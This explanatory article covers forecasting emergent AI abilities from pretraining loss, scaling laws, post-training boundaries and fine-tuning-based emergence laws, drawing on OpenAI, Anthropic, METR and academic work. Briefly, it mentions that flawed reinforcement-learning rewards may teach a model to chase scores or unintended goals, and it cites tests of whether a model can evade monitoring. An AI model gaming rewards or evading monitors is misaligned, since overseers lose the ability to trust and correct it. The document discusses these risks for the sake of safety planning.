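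Once one model has crossed such a threshold, a developer can use the scaling law to estimate how much training another model of the same family will need to reach the same loss. But the scores from before the crossing did not show that the threshold would be 2.2 rather than 2.0. Du and colleagues accept this, and define an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher losses and present at lower ones, and that cannot be predicted by extrapolating the scores of the higher-loss models.

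### Loss and new abilities at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company measures the loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, on a held-out part of its internal code. The middle column of the table shows the typical probability of the correct next token implied by each loss, assuming natural logarithms.

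| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 0.40 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.45 | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 0.47 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

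Small differences in loss per token compound over a long text. If the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token, the correct continuation of 100 tokens becomes about 3.3 million times as probable, because the reduction of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, and e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million.

Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, said more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the post in the newsletter thezvi.

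OpenAI's figures locate the changes less precisely than the checkpoints of Du and colleagues did, because they are the losses of the models OpenAI happened to build. An ability listed at 0.76 could have begun at any loss between that model's and the previous model's. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the major results began when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the jump but doubts that the account shows the lower loss caused it, since many things about the models improve over time.

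Pachocki lists four limits of log-perplexity as a shared measure:

- Developers train and test on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare.
- The number does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible, because nobody knows how unpredictable the code really is.

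The unknown floor makes it hard to judge how large an improvement is. If the floor is 0.40, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 19 per cent of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.60, the same step removes 44 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, so a flattening loss curve would not mean that abilities had stopped growing.

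The first limit has a partial remedy. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, using the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For developers with different tokenizers, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total surprise by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens.

### Equal losses and unequal abilities

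In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf and published its loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit on development.

The strongest part of his case is a comparison of models whose losses and abilities come apart. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures, where the capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

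| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, has the same figures. Anthropic's own models show a smaller version of the pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The scores do not seem to be an artifact of Anthropic's method. Epoch AI, the research group behind the public version of the index, gives o1 a score of 142.67 and o3 a score of 147.06. It also estimates that the best score rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1, which does not appear in the loss, therefore equals about a year of progress at the faster rate and more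 than two and a half years at the slower one.

A limit of 0.89, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This rules out loss as the only measure of ability. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's broader view, in which pretraining creates latent capabilities and later training brings them out. On that view, loss indicates what a model could do after suitable training, and GPT-4.5 scored below o3 because it lacked the same training in reasoning. Giving both pretrained models identical reinforcement learning would test this, though the result would also depend on how far such training can build new procedures instead of bringing out existing ones.

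Kaplan has two further objections. Developers could change the number by altering how they train a model or format the evaluation, without much changing the model's abilities. A limit on pretraining could also lead them to use more reinforcement learning, in which flawed rewards may teach a model to seek high scores or pursue other unintended goals.

### How fast is the loss falling?

Even if abilities did arrive at known losses, a forecaster would still need to know when models would reach those losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 published log-perplexity figures. The lines meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

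Extending the first line for nine months gives a fall of about 0.017, while the second line gives 0.117. The next fall of 0.07 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. Scaling laws alone do not predict such an acceleration. If computation grows by the same factor every year, they imply that loss falls by less each year. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI's contribution to the work.

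The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small test set makes each figure less reliable but is less likely to create a bend, since OpenAI tests every model on the same text and an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all.

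GPT-4o used a newer tokenizer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. Suppose a passage of code has a total surprise of 900. If the old tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the new one splits it into 950, the loss is 0.95, although the model predicts the code equally well. An uncorrected change could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the line before 2026 look too flat. It would not explain the steep fall among later models that share a tokenizer.

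Someone who tracked only pretraining loss during the flat stretch would have missed most of OpenAI's progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025 must therefore have come from post-training and reasoning.

### From computation to loss to a score

Developers who want to forecast a particular score usually work in two stages. They first train a series of small models and fit a scaling law that predicts the loss from the amount of computation. The loss here is often the average surprise at the correct answers to the test's questions, which is more relevant than the loss on general text. They then fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy:

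accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the highest possible score minus b, k sets the steepness, and L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise. To forecast a large model's score, they calculate its loss from the first formula and put the result into the second.

Errors in the first stage can grow in the second. For a four-option test with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 20 and L₀ = 0.80, a predicted loss of 0.80 gives a predicted accuracy of 62.5 per cent. If the actual loss is 0.77, the accuracy is 73 per cent, so an error of 4 per cent in the loss produces an error of almost 11 percentage points in the accuracy.

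The bigger difficulty is that the curve is almost flat before the rise, so small models scoring near chance give hardly any information about when the rise will come. If a second test had the same formula but its midpoint at a loss of 0.70, models with a loss of 1.00 would score 26.3 per cent on the first test and 25.2 per cent on the second. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is about 1.4 points, so a developer could not tell the two curves apart. At a loss of 0.80, however, the scores would be 62.5 and 34 per cent.

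### Fitting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the middle step. In 130 experiments at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They found that when the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed, a simple formula predicts accuracy from computation C:

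−ln Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, Q is the accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A and α are constants for each benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same type of curve in 2023 to explain apparent jumps after the fact, but with model size instead of computation.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ operations scores 32.5 per cent on a four-option test, and one trained with 10²¹ scores 47.5 per cent. Their scores corrected for guessing, Q, are 0.1 and 0.3, so −ln Q is 2.30 and 1.20. The tenfold increase in computation has multiplied −ln Q by 0.52. Another tenfold increase should reduce it to 0.63, which corresponds to a corrected score of 0.53 and an ordinary score of 65 per cent.

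Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants on runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, direct predictions were off by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. The researchers attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to inaccuracies accumulating across the stages. On average, the two-stage formulas also fit the smaller models less closely, so the choice of formulas may contribute to the errors.

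These forecasts are good, but they apply to abilities that have already begun to show. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores disturbed the fit. The forecast depends on how −ln Q changes, and on a four-option test −ln Q falls from 4.3 to 3.2 when the score rises from 26 to 28 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers say that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which differs from task to task.

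The training data matter just as much. When the group trained on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, the same formula worked for eight benchmarks of general knowledge and language, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A forecast based on computation therefore holds only for a fixed mixture of data, and a developer who adds more mathematics to the next model's training data needs a new forecast.

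Repeated attempts offer one way of seeing an ability sooner. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues also modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Their formula combines computation and k:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ (ln C)(ln k)

The fitted α and β are negative when more computation and more attempts help, and δ allows extra attempts to help larger models more. The formula, fitted to smaller training runs with up to 32 attempts, predicted the remaining cases with an average relative error of about 8 per cent. A model that almost never succeeds at the first attempt may succeed often enough in 100 attempts for a forecaster to extrapolate from its success rate, though this doesn't help if every attempt fails.

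### What the best models can do with a given amount of computation

Forecasts from pretraining runs leave out post-training, which greatly changed the scores of OpenAI's models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates what the best post-trained models achieve with a given amount of pretraining computation. It uses results from about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly tested ones on six benchmarks.

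For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores, which they call a capability boundary:

boundary = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the logarithm of the computation, y₀ is the lowest level, H is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about 2 per cent of the models lie above the fitted curve. Using the highest scores instead would have made the result depend on outliers.

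At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems and 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Pretrained models scored close to the boundary on tests of knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. They also often scored lower than pretrained models trained with less computation, whereas the boundary rose much more consistently as computation increased. The amount of computation therefore predicts the score a model can reach after post-training better than it predicts the score of the pretrained version.

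To see how long such a curve stays valid, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period of a few months and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics, performance kept improving, and more than 2 per cent of the new models scored above the old curve. A better training method can make a curve out of date at any time, and the researchers treat an unexpected number of models above it as a signal to fit it again.

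This tests whether the relationship lasts, but it provides little evidence about larger models, because Zhang and colleagues compared the periods only where their ranges of computation overlapped. Their overall measure of reliability is also not very demanding, since even a flat line that ignored computation missed the intended share by only 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curves. The most useful result may be that past results became outdated fastest in mathematics, where recent models have also surprised people most.

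### Making an ability appear early

None of these methods works on a task where every available model is still guessing. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine addressed this case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They found that fine-tuning on a task makes models begin to beat chance at an earlier point in scaling than they would with a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier this point came. Their method uses the pattern to work backwards:

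1. Take several small models that all score at chance when they see only a few examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune copies of each model on different amounts of data from the task.
3. For each amount of data, find the point on the scale of pretraining at which the fine-tuned models start to beat chance.
4. Fit a formula for how this point moves with the amount of data, which the researchers call an emergence law.
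5. Extend the formula down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

Suppose that models fine-tuned on 8,000 examples begin to succeed at a pretraining loss of 2.5, those fine-tuned on 2,000 at 2.4, and those fine-tuned on 500 at 2.3. Each fourfold cut in the fine-tuning data lowers the required loss by 0.1. Three more cuts bring the number of examples down to about eight, as in an ordinary prompt, so the forecast is that models without fine-tuning will begin to succeed at a loss of about 2.0.

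Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, a benchmark of common-sense questions and one of grammatical judgement. Larger models had already passed the threshold on all four, so the predictions could be checked against known results. In some cases, results from the small models correctly predicted what would happen with up to four times as much training computation.

This method addresses the problem of the flat curve most directly, but it predicts only a factor of four ahead. At four of the five jumps listed earlier from the 2022 survey, the gap between neighbouring models was larger than that. The method also needs training examples for the task, and it assumes that the trend continues from thousands of examples down to a handful. A developer worried about a dangerous ability may not need that extrapolation, because if fine-tuning on a small amount of data already produces the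 ability, users who can fine-tune the model can produce it too.

### Warning signs inside the network

Changes inside a network sometimes come before changes in its scores, so measuring them could in principle give a warning while the scores are still flat. Nearly all the demonstrations so far, including those with the progress measures for grokking and the local learning coefficient, have used finished training runs.

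Identifying a warning signal in hindsight makes it seem more reliable than it is. A researcher who knows when a jump in capability happened can try many internal quantities and keep one that moved beforehand. Researchers also rarely count false alarms in such studies, because they examine the periods before known jumps and not the many times the same quantity moved and no jump followed.

Because real transitions are rare, even a signal with a low false-alarm rate can give mostly false warnings. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 combinations of an ability and a stretch of training, and ten of them contain a real transition. If a signal catches nine of the ten but also goes off in 5 per cent of the other 990, it gives about 50 false alarms, and only about 15 per cent of its warnings are correct.

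A convincing test would specify in advance the quantity to measure, the level that counts as a warning, the ability it should predict and how soon that ability should follow. The researchers would then train new networks and count hits, misses and false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites recent calls for research on the workings of networks to make falsifiable and reproducible claims, and such a forecast would meet both requirements.

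Some results come closer to real forecasts. The exaggerated prompts that revealed the small image models' hidden ability don't depend on the finished model, so a developer could use them during training, but they detect only abilities that have already formed. In the experiments on puzzles with failing tools, the model's starting success rate did predict whether reinforcement learning would succeed, but that rate is not an internal measurement.

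Prediction is harder in practice for large models because the same ability can appear at very different times in runs with different random seeds, and developers usually train a frontier model only once. A warning level calibrated on small networks may therefore be wrong for the frontier model, and the developer would have no second run to check it against.

### Known abilities and unknown ones

Predicting when a known ability will appear is different from predicting which new ability will appear. For a known ability, a forecaster can write a test, look for partial success on it, fine-tune small models and fit a curve. The forecasts above succeeded under these conditions, over increases in computation of about four to seven times.

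A test that gives no credit before full success gives little idea of how close that success is. OpenAI knew exactly which mathematical ability it was looking for and had tested for it for more than a year, but an open problem stays unsolved whether a model is one step or 100 steps from a proof. Scores on slightly easier problems, or expert ratings of partial arguments, might have shown progress earlier. Pachocki now thinks that pretraining research could see a similar surge of advances as soon as 2027. He is arguing by analogy with mathematics, and he acknowledges that AI research depends more on experiments, which a model cannot replace by reasoning alone.

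An unknown ability has no test results to extrapolate, and the average loss doesn't help to identify it either. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.0004. The drop from 0.76 to 0.69 could come from 175 abilities of this size, or from none if the model instead gets slightly better at predicting everything.

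Pachocki's forecast for losses from 0.68 to 0.70 therefore differs in kind from a forecast of a benchmark score. He expects new transformative abilities in that range because earlier falls in loss brought some, but he says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because almost any surprising result could count as a success. It is still a reason to test widely before using a model with a loss in that range.

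Both companies' proposals account for the possibility that forecasts fail. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor models has reached a specific milestone. IT之家 reports that Kaplan prefers to combine capability scores after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and reviews by outside auditors who work inside the company. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor, so that testers have time to find unpredicted abilities before the model influences the next one.
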